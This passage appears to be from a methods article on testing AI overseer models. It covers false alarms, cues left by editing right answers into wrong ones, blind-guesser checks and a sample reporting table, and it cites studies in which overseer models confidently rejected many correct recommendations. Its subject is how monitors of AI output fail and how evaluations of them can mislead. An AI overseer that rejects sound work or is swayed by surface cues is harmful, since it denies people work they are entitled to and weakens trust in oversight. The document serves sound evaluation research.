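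Evaluations that credit overseers for naming flaws must also measure false alarms. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, overseers caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations, averaged over the five models, and named the criterion that the recommendation broke 98.1% of the time. But when the excerpts had no restaurant names, they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that came with no account of the checking, and 60% of those with the most elaborate account. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 96% of the latter. Its average stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

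An overseer who lists ten possible flaws in every answer will sometimes name the planted one by luck. To correct for this, the experimenter can ask for only the most serious flaw, or count each unfounded claim as a false alarm. The score for named flaws may still understate the skill of some overseers, who can tell that an argument fails without being able to explain why, so it makes sense to report ordinary accuracy as well.

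### Rewriting right answers by the same process

Correcting scores afterwards is less reliable than preventing the cue. For example, if a model creates wrong answers by editing right ones, it can also edit other right answers in a way that keeps them right, so that both the right and wrong answers show signs of editing.

The harmless edits must closely resemble the harmful ones. Ebadian and colleagues convert both plans in a pair to a shared format after their checks, which removes differences in layout but not in content. They found that overseer models sometimes repeated the altered plan's justification for the flawed step as evidence that the step was sound. If such justifications appear only in altered plans, they are a cue, even though they make the plans sound better. A matching harmless edit would add a justification for a valid but unusual choice in the original plan.

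Rewritten right answers also make it possible to measure how much the signs of editing affect overseers. Suppose that overseers judge answers one at a time, with these results:

| Answers | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Constructed wrong answers | 75% |
| Right answers, rewritten | 25% |
| Right answers, untouched | 15% |

If half of the answers are wrong, the overseers' accuracy is 80% when the right answers are untouched and 75% when they have been rewritten. The lower figure is fairer because the right and wrong answers have then been through the same process. The overseers rejected rewritten right answers 10 percentage points more often than untouched ones, probably because of signs of editing, although the model may also have introduced real errors by accident. Experts or an automatic test should confirm that the rewritten answers are still right. The experimenter should also repeat the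 blind test, because a model told to do harm may still write differently from one told to do none.

### What a report should state

Some recent oversight papers already report part of what readers need. Chen and colleagues report each overseer's false alarms and the share of rejections made for the right reason. Ebadian and colleagues audit the reasons and have people check the labels. Namjoo and colleagues set a good example for the blind test, because they list the features their classifier used, keep both answers of a pair in the same fold, and give an interval for the result.

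A complete report needs only a few lines. Here is one for an invented experiment with 400 pairs:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the guessers could not see | The question. They saw both answers in random order |
| Who guessed | Three language models from different companies, each trained on four-fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest |
| Blind accuracy | 60% for each model (95% interval 55–65%) |
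| Overseer accuracy on all pairs | 80% (320 of 400) |
| Overseer accuracy on pairs that all three guessers got right | 92% (110 of 120) |
| Overseer accuracy on the other pairs | 75% (210 of 280) |
| Range after correction | 75–80% |
| False alarms | Overseers claimed a flaw in 15 of 60 extra pairs in which both answers were right (25%, interval 16–37%) |

The extra pairs are necessary because a forced choice between two answers yields only the share correct, which doesn't measure how readily overseers reject good work. An experiment with single answers already measures this by how often overseers reject the right ones.

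Intervals are especially important for small subsets. Namjoo and colleagues tested 51 pairs that appear both in their cleaned version of TruthfulQA and in a short version made by other researchers. The AUC was 0.485, close to chance, but the interval of 0.393 to 0.591 is too wide to show that the cues were gone. On their full cleaned set of 476 pairs, the interval was 0.503 to 0.557, so the six features still separate right from wrong answers slightly better than chance.

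If the experimenter filtered out items before the experiment, with a method such as Audit-Prune, the report should also state how many items were removed and which guesser was used to select them. The experimenter should then measure blind accuracy with a guesser that was not used in the filtering.
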